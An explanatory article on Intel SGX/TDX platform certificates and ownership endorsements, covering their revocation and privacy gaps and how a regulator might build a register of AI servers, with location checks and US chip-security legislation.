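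The result therefore depends almost entirely on which root certificates the verifier trusts, and Bronk and colleagues leave that choice to each verifier. They define no hierarchy of issuers and no standard way to distribute the roots. The hospital has a contract only with the AI company, so it can't get the hosting company's root certificate as part of a contract with that company. It would have to find the certificate on the hosting company's website or rely on a list that somebody else keeps. Two hospitals with different lists could disagree about whether a server has a known owner, even if they see the same quote and POE.

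Trusting a root certificate isn't enough either. If the hospital trusts the hosting company to say which servers it owns, it should not let that company name the owner of a server at a bank. The draft recommends that verifiers report the issuer along with the owner so that customers can notice a mismatch. A cautious hospital would accept a POE only if the issuer and owner are the same, or if it has approved that issuer for that owner.

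The same PIID can also have several POEs that name different owners. The draft requires a separate POE for each owner but gives no rule for choosing between them. There can be an innocent reason for the different names, such as a joint venture, but the server may also have been sold.

### A server sold in its second year

If the hosting company signs the sample statement on June 2, 2026, and sells the server on March 1, 2028, the POE will not expire until more than three years after the sale.

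The period is five years because that is the default in Intel's software. Bronk and colleagues set no maximum, but they advise issuers to use short periods and suggest renewing POEs whenever Intel carries out a TCB recovery.

There is also no built-in way to revoke one POE. An issuer can revoke the certificates above it, which affects every statement that depends on them. What the hospital sees after the sale depends on what the seller did:

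| Seller's action | Owner the hospital sees |
|---|---|
| None | csp.example, until June 2, 2031 |
| Resets the server's keys before the sale | None, until someone signs a POE for the new PIID |
| Revokes the signing certificate | None, if the hospital has the current revocation data |
| Used six-month statements and stops renewing them | csp.example, for up to six months |

**No action.** The buyer can put the server in a garage, attach a probe to its memory and show customers a POE that names the hosting company. The buyer may also get a new POE in its own name, and the server would then have two valid POEs. An honest buyer would show the new one. The hospital can't count on seeing both, because POEs are sent separately from quotes and it may see only the one the buyer sends.

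The draft recommends an SGX Factory Reset whenever a server changes owner. The reset gives the server a new PIID, so older POEs no longer match any machine. This is the cleanest solution, and the hosting company can do it without telling any customer. The company should also destroy its backups of the old platform keys, because a buyer who restored them could presumably make the old POE match again.

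If someone extracted the PCK before the reset, quotes forged with it would still match the old POE until that POE expired or Intel revoked the PCK certificate.

Bronk and colleagues suggest a separate intermediate authority for each fleet, customer or batch, so that revoking a certificate invalidates fewer POEs. If one server in a batch of 100 is sold, revoking the batch's authority means signing new POEs for the other 99. An issuer could also use a separate signing certificate for each server. That would come close to revoking POEs one at a time, but the issuer would have thousands of certificates to manage.

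Short-lived statements limit the problem even if nobody remembers the sale, provided that the renewal process checks the inventory. Letting the signing certificate expire is a poor substitute. If the hosting company gets a new certificate for the same key, the buyer could copy it from another server's POE and attach it to the old statement, because the signature doesn't cover the certificate chain. To prevent this, the company would also need to change the key.

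The refresh address is optional, and the draft describes it only as a hint about where to find a later statement. A verifier that already has a copy doesn't have to contact anyone. The address could still work as a kind of revocation if the hospital insisted on a newly downloaded POE for every check and the hosting company deleted the file on the day of the sale.

Theft is harder to deal with than a sale because the owner can't reset a stolen server. The server keeps its PIID when the thief restarts it, so the hosting company has to revoke a certificate or wait for the statement to expire. Flashbots expects large cloud companies to monitor their inventories automatically, but notes that the guarantee depends on how well they do it. It also mentions a revocation request, similar to Intel's revocation of PCK certificates, as an alternative to a reset. The draft doesn't provide such a request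 for individual POEs. Sakurai's proposal, which would let an owner immediately withdraw its endorsement of a server, would require an addition to the format.

### What a statement gives away

Anyone with two quotes can already tell from the PIID whether they came from the same platform. Bronk and colleagues warn that a POE also reveals the owner of the PIID to everyone who receives it, and ask issuers to consider whether that is acceptable before giving POEs to people they don't trust.

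Disclosing a POE can also reveal who owned the server behind quotes collected earlier. If a data broker has collected quotes from an anonymous service since 2026 and obtains the server's POE in 2028, it can attach the owner's name to two years of old quotes, provided the PIID hasn't changed. A reset would separate future quotes from the old ones but wouldn't remove anything from the broker's files.

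The refresh address in the example contains the PIID. If the hosting company let anyone download the files, a person with a quote could try the matching address to find out whether the server was the company's, much as with Google's registry. The company could prevent this by sending POEs only to its own customers, but that would make them harder for outsiders to check.

### What exists so far

Intel has released open-source tools for creating and checking POEs. The first version of its *POE Generator*, which Benny_Intel announced on Intel's forum by May 2026, could only extract PIIDs and PRIDs and write them to a file. Intel planned to distribute later versions with its other DCAP software. According to Bronk and colleagues, the Generator could also build and sign complete POEs by July. The *POE Evaluator* reads a POE, compares its PIID with the server's evidence and reports the owner's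 name.

A hosting company can therefore start signing POEs without Intel's permission, except for Xeon E machines, which have no PIID. The POE is a separate file that Intel's ordinary quote check doesn't require, so customers have to do some work too. Flashbots reports that Intel's design could later put endorsements inside the quotes, and that other processor makers could adopt the same approach. The current format identifies only Intel platforms, so an AMD version would need its own identifiers.

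No cloud company appears to have announced that it issues POEs. The draft lists only Intel's two tools as implementations, and Flashbots wrote in 2026 that it knew of no concrete timetable for deployment. Bronk and colleagues use the domain names of Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds, but only to illustrate what an owner's name should look like. For now, a customer who wants a cloud company's own statement about a particular TDX host has to use Google's registry.

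## A regulator's register built on these certificates

A regulator would need more from these certificates than the hospital does. The hospital asks about one server and can take its records elsewhere if it isn't satisfied, but a regulator has to keep track of every server that a rule covers, including any that the operator would rather hide.

In a hypothetical case, an AI company has 2,000 two-socket Xeon servers, each with eight graphics processors (GPUs), in three data centres. A new rule requires a regulator to know where the servers are and who runs them, and the regulator decides to base its register on the PPID.

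### Enrolling the servers

The regulator first has to connect each PPID to a machine that somebody has seen. A quote that arrives over the internet can't do this, because it could come from any genuine Xeon server. An inspector could enrol a server on site like this:

1. The operator switches on SGX and resets the platform keys while the inspector watches.
2. The inspector copies the new platform manifest from the server and sends it to Intel's Registration Service, which checks it and returns the new PPID.
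3. The operator fetches the PCK certificate and stores it on the server.
4. The inspector unplugs every network cable and connects a laptop.
5. The laptop sends a random number to a small enclave that the regulator wrote, and the enclave returns an SGX quote containing that number.
6. The laptop checks the quote against collateral downloaded that morning and compares its PPID with the one from Intel.
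7. The inspector writes down the serial numbers of the chassis and the GPUs.

A PCK extracted before the reset can't sign for the server's new identity. The new manifest also gives the regulator the PRIDs of both processors. Unplugging the cables prevents the server from relaying the laptop's request to another machine. An SGX quote is enough because it leads to the same PPID as a TDX quote, so the company doesn't have to move its AI software into a trust domain.

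If this takes half an hour per server, the whole fleet takes 1,000 hours, or 25 weeks for one inspector. A cheaper plan would be to accept quotes remotely and visit a random sample. If k of the N entries are false and inspectors visit n servers, their chance of finding at least one false entry is roughly

1 − (1 − n/N)ᵏ.

If 100 of the 2,000 entries are false, inspectors who visit 60 servers have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. If only 10 are false, they would have to visit about 520 for the same chance. Sampling therefore works against large-scale cheating but could easily miss a handful of false entries.

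For each server, the regulator would record:

| Entry | Where it comes from | Use |
|---|---|---|
| PPID and PIID | PCK certificate | Recognising the server in later quotes |
| FMSPC and patch level | PCK certificate | Noticing a different type of machine or an old certificate |
| Two PRIDs | Platform manifest | Recognising the processors after a reset |
| Chassis serial number and address | Inspector | Finding the machine |
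| GPU serial numbers | Inspector | Checking later that the GPUs are still there |
| Owner and operator | Company records | Knowing whom to ask |
| The quote and that day's collateral | Laptop | Proving the entry to a court or auditor |

Only the first two rows come from evidence that the regulator can obtain again remotely.

### Timing the challenges

After enrolment, the regulator occasionally sends each server a new random number, at times the company shouldn't be able to predict, and expects a fresh quote in return. If challenges always came on the first of the month, the company could lend a server to someone else for the rest of the month. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) raises the same concern about a US proposal that allows "periodic" inspections of AI chips, since owners who expect inspectors can move incriminating equipment first.

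Suppose each server has a probability p of receiving a challenge on any given day. The chance that a server misses at least one challenge while it is out of reach for d days is

1 − (1 − p)ᵈ.

With p = 1/30, the regulator sends about 67 challenges a day. A server that disappears for 30 days has a 64% chance of missing at least one, and after 90 days the chance is 95%. Challenging every server daily would reveal the absence sooner, but the regulator would also have to ask about every server that was off for maintenance.

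A few times a year, the regulator should challenge all 2,000 servers at once and allow only a few minutes for the answers. This guards against an owner who uses backups of old platform keys to make one machine appear as several. Switching between backups requires turning SGX off and restarting, so one machine couldn't answer under two PPIDs within the deadline unless the owner had extracted the PCKs.

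### What the regulator sees when something changes

| Event | Next answer | How to find out more |
|---|---|---|
| Security update | Same PPID, usually with a new certificate | No need |
| New processor, added to the existing platform | Same PPID | Ask for repair records |
| Factory reset | Unknown PPID | Get the new manifest and compare PRIDs |
| Sale abroad | Same PPID if the buyer cooperates, otherwise none | Time the replies or visit |
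| SGX switched off | None | Visit |
| Key stolen | Same PPID, possibly from another computer | Visit, and ask Intel to revoke the certificate |
| Relay | Same PPID, from the expected network address | Time the replies or visit |

An unknown PPID can have an innocent explanation. Intel lists wiped flash memory among the events that require a new registration, because the flash holds the shared platform keys. A failed firmware update could therefore have the same effect as a deliberate reset. In either case, the rule should require the company to send the regulator a new manifest within a few days. If both PRIDs match the existing entry, the regulator can update it without a visit.

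**A sale abroad** might go undetected. The buyer could keep the server running in another country and answer every challenge, and the PPID would still be correct. To disguise the network address, the seller could leave a cheap computer in the old rack to forward each challenge to the server and send back its quote. Although this is a relay, every signature would be valid and the quote would come from the right server.

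The regulator could detect this by timing the replies. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a machine that replies within t milliseconds can't be more than about 100t kilometres away. If a computer in Frankfurt gets a reply in 5 milliseconds, the machine is within about 500 kilometres. A server in Singapore, about 10,000 kilometres away, would need at least 100 milliseconds, and forwarding the message could only add to that delay.

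Producing a quote takes too long for this measurement. The enclave should instead create a signing key in advance, put the key's hash in a quote, and then sign short timed messages with that key. Each reply would then be quick and linked to a PPID. The method can't rule out that the server is in a nearby warehouse, and it fails if a thief has the PCK and runs a forged enclave near the regulator's computer.

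The regulator also can't use quotes to follow a server in transit, because a server produces them only when it is switched on and connected. A hidden tracker can work in a closed crate. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025), citing Reuters, reports that US officials hid trackers in some shipments of advanced chips in 2025.

**Servers that don't answer** would probably cause the regulator the most work. Suppose that in one month 1,958 servers answer correctly, 12 answer with unknown PPIDs and 30 don't answer. The manifests account for the 12. Of the 30, perhaps 18 are awaiting repair, nine lost their SGX setting in a firmware update, and the company has secretly sold three. All 30 look the same in the register, so somebody has to visit or demand other evidence. A small agency could struggle with this. Transformer's *Chip location verification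 is the new export control battleground* describes the resources of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls, as "extremely constrained".

### Which AI servers have these certificates

The regulator can ask about an enrolled server that stops answering, but it would have no such signal for a server the company never enrolled. An AI company that doesn't use confidential computing has no reason to enable SGX and register its servers, so they would have no PCK certificates. To look for undeclared servers, the regulator would need purchase records or electricity bills. If each server draws 10 kilowatts, a declared fleet of 2,000 should use about 20 megawatts before cooling, so a bill showing 30 megawatts would be a reason to ask what else is running.

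Many AI servers can't take part at all because their host processors, the ordinary processors that run the operating system and feed work to the accelerators, don't come from Intel:

| System | Host processor | Can have a PCK certificate? |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia DGX H100 | 4th Gen Xeon Scalable | Yes |
| Nvidia DGX B200 | 5th Gen Xeon Scalable | Yes |
| Nvidia DGX B300 | Xeon 6 | Yes |
| Google A3 | 4th Gen Xeon Scalable | Yes |
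| Nvidia DGX A100 | AMD EPYC | No |
| Google G4 | AMD EPYC | No |
| Nvidia GB200 NVL72 and GB300 NVL72 | Nvidia Grace, an Arm design | No |

The last row shows a serious gap. An NVL72 is a rack with 72 GPUs and 36 Grace processors, built for the largest AI workloads. A register of Xeon hosts would include a company's eight-GPU servers but leave out its most powerful machines. This gap could also encourage a company that dislikes the rule to buy NVL72 racks instead. The regulator could add AMD servers using AMD's chip identifiers, as the Proof of Cloud Alliance does, but would need a different method for Grace.

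### From the host to its accelerators

The regulator cares about the host mainly because of the eight GPUs attached to it, but the PPID belongs to the Xeon platform. If the company removed all eight GPUs and shipped them abroad, the host would answer the next challenge as before. A register of 2,000 PPIDs is therefore weak evidence about the location of 16,000 GPUs.

The inspector's list of serial numbers is good evidence for the day of the visit. Between visits, the regulator could ask for the GPUs' own attestation evidence, which recent Nvidia models can produce. But the regulator's enclave would have to get this evidence through the host's operating system, which the company controls. The company could therefore fetch it from GPUs in another computer, as TEE.fail demonstrated.

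A trust domain with the GPUs attached could give better evidence, because its own driver can set up an encrypted connection to each GPU. But the company would have to either interrupt its AI work for the check or run that work under TDX all the time. Sealing the server's case would be simpler and would let inspectors quickly see whether anyone had opened it.

### Chip-security proposals in the United States

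US lawmakers have concentrated on the accelerators. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, is meant to stop smugglers from diverting advanced AI chips to China and other restricted countries. The Senate's version of the annual defence bill would include it, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, July 2026). On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott signalled support for the chip measures for the first time, according to *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes this as the last approval the bills needed to join the defence package. As of December 4, Congress hadn't passed the package.

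The final wording could differ from earlier versions. The version that Huizenga (2026) offered in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, a proposed change to the House defence bill dated June 28, would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered products that go to or move within foreign countries. It accepts several kinds of mechanism:

- regular audits or inventories at the approved destination;
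- regular statements from a reliable company that all its products are accounted for;
- location checks that measure how long a chip takes to answer a trusted server;
- other methods that show "with significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the product.

The amendment doesn't mention PCK certificates or any other certificate for a host processor. It excludes ordinary central processors such as Xeons, but it covers export category 4A090, computers containing restricted chips, so a complete server with eight advanced GPUs could be a covered product. The amendment calls the company statements in the second item "attestations", which can be confusing here because they don't have to involve any cryptography.

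Commerce could perhaps accept the hypothetical register under the last item if the regulator combined it with timed replies and inspections. The amendment doesn't direct Commerce to require physical changes to hardware for location checks, and getting a quote from an existing Xeon server requires none. Commerce could also require reports when a mechanism still can't confirm that a product is where it should be after a reasonable time for repairs, which would give the regulator a legal basis for following up on servers that don't reply.

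The rules wouldn't apply to products inside the United States. If the 2,000 servers were in Iowa, the regulator would need another law.

Policy researchers have also proposed registers, again mainly for the accelerators. *Location Verification for AI Chips* (Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, 2024) recommends combining a central chip registry with location checks based on response times. In its September 2026 report *Tracking AI Chips*, the Georgetown University research centre CSET prefers a central system of timed checks, with physical inspections to investigate leads. CSET wants a single body to know each chip's intended location, even if the chip changes hands several times. The hypothetical regulator would do this for its 2,000 hosts.

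Nvidia has begun to build something similar for its own chips. Its Fleet Intelligence software, announced in December 2025, lets customers monitor chips across their data centres. According to Faisal, Nvidia said on November 30, 2026 that it would require the software at "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that specialise in AI computing) outside the United States, and that US auditors could use it to track processors. If that works, a regulator interested only in Nvidia's GPUs may not need to identify them through their hosts.

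### Three ways to get the data

| Route | Legal power it needs | What the regulator gets |
|---|---|---|
| Operators submit quotes | A duty to enrol servers and answer challenges, and a right to inspect | Current evidence from each declared server |
| Intel discloses its records | A power to demand records from a processor maker | Which processors belong to which platforms, if Intel keeps this |
| An authority or auditor signs endorsements | Rules on who may sign, and a duty to have a current endorsement | A signed owner's name for each PIID |

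**Quotes from operators.** The law would have to define which servers count, how soon a company must enrol a new one, and what happens when a server doesn't answer. It should also require companies to report resets, repairs and sales. Huizenga's amendment provides some of the necessary powers for exported products. Commerce could verify their ownership and location, keep a record of where each one is and who uses it, and demand the information for this record from companies involved in selling, distributing or guarding them. None of these provisions would make an undeclared server produce a quote.

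Intel's records could help make the register complete because Intel deals with every server that anyone registers. But the records would cover the servers of banks and hospitals as well as AI companies, without reliably naming these organizations, so a regulator that requested all of them would collect a lot of irrelevant data.

The regulator could make a narrower, more useful request by sending Intel the 4,000 PRIDs from its register and asking which platforms those processors have joined since enrolment. It could then learn of a reset that the company hadn't reported, or a processor that had moved to another server. This works only if Intel keeps the PRIDs.

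It's also uncertain whether Huizenga's amendment would let Commerce make this request. The amendment would let Commerce demand information from anyone involved in designing or manufacturing a covered product. Commerce could argue that Intel helps to make a covered server by supplying its processors, but Intel could answer that the amendment excludes those processors. A regulator outside the United States would also have the problem of enforcing its demand against an American company.

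Any order to Intel should exclude the platform keys that Intel stores after direct registration. If the regulator held those keys, a leak could let someone forge the servers' quotes.

**Signed endorsements.** A public authority could sign Platform Ownership Endorsements itself or license auditors to do so. Intel's draft leaves open whose root certificates a verifier should trust, and the law could settle this by having the regulator publish an official list. The hospital could then use the same endorsements to find out who owns its server.

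If each endorsement lasted 90 days, the issuer would sign about 8,000 a year for the fleet. Software can do the signing quickly, so most of the work is checking that the company still has each server. An auditor who skips that check produces statements that look just as valid. The format also has no field for a location, so the regulator would have to keep addresses separately or extend the format.

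It would be best to require quotes from operators, since only quotes provide current evidence about a particular machine. Endorsements would then help customers, and the narrow request to Intel would be a useful check on resets. Under Huizenga's amendment, an endorsement could also support a company's regular statement that its products are accounted for, provided the company kept continuous, secure control of them.

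### Is the chain enough to identify a server?

The argument that the PPID is enough for a register is that Intel signs it, every registered server has a different one, and a company can't invent a new one. The regulator can check it at almost no cost on hardware that companies already own. Intel suggests using platform certificates in this way, and Google's registry already does. A company that avoids the register by switching SGX off has to explain why its servers produce no quotes, and one that resets a server has to explain the new PPID. To maintain a false identity, a company has to attack its own hardware or run a relay.

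A regulator may not need certainty either. CSET expects location checks on chips, despite their significant shortcomings, to help by "generating leads and imposing costs on chip smugglers". By that standard, a register is useful if it directs inspectors to 30 silent servers out of 2,000.

The counterargument is that the company under investigation also guards the servers. It has as much time as it wants to reset them or extract their keys, and it chooses which servers to declare. The certificates would then give precise information about the servers it declares honestly and very little about the rest.

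Even a correct identity may not show a regulator who is using a server's computing power. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore, which could be running services for an American company or training models for an intermediary with ties to China. The PPID would be the same in both cases, so a register of owners would also need customer records to identify the user.

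The second argument is more convincing if the certificates are the regulator's only evidence. The first is more convincing if an inspector has enrolled each server in person, because the regulator can then use quotes to decide where to inspect next instead of treating them as proof of compliance.

### Objections from operators

In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chip companies including Nvidia, called the Chip Security Act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) gives a different account from Bill Foster, a member of Congress who cosponsors the bill. He said Nvidia's representatives told him in technical discussions that the company could do the tracking, but never put this in writing. Nvidia didn't respond to requests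 for comment.

This objection is weaker for PCK certificates, since companies already produce and check quotes every day. But enrolling and visiting thousands of servers is untested.

**Security.** The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* compares chip tracking to the Clipper chip, a US encryption device with built-in government access. In 1994 a researcher found a major design flaw in the device, which its supporters had said was secure. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* replies that the act doesn't require a kill switch or any other mechanism that would interfere with how a chip works.

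A register of PPIDs would need no new access to the hardware, but it would put the regulator's enclave on 2,000 production servers, where the company couldn't look inside it. A company could reasonably refuse to run it without seeing its source code, so the regulator should publish the code and let companies build the enclave themselves and compare its measurement with the official one. The enclave needs to do very little beyond answering challenges.

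The register would be commercially sensitive because it would show how many servers the company has, which processors they use, where they are and how fast the fleet is growing. Competitors would like to know this, and so would anyone planning to steal or sabotage the machines. If the register leaked, anyone with old quotes could also match their PPIDs to the company and a building.

The regulator could limit the damage by storing a keyed hash instead of each PPID:

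entry = HMAC(K, PPID)

HMAC is a standard way of combining a hash function with a secret key, here K. When a quote arrives, the regulator computes the HMAC of its PPID and looks it up in the register. A thief who stole the register without K couldn't match it to PPIDs from old quotes. With an ordinary hash, a thief who had a quote could hash its PPID and search the register for the result. The regulator would have to apply HMAC to the PIIDs and PRIDs too, and encrypt the saved quotes.

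This protects the company from outsiders but doesn't hide the size of its fleet from the regulator. CSET recommends that a certified third party run the infrastructure for chip location checks, to avoid conflicts of interest. A similar body could keep this register and give the regulator only the entries that need investigating. The regulator would then have to trust that body to notice them.
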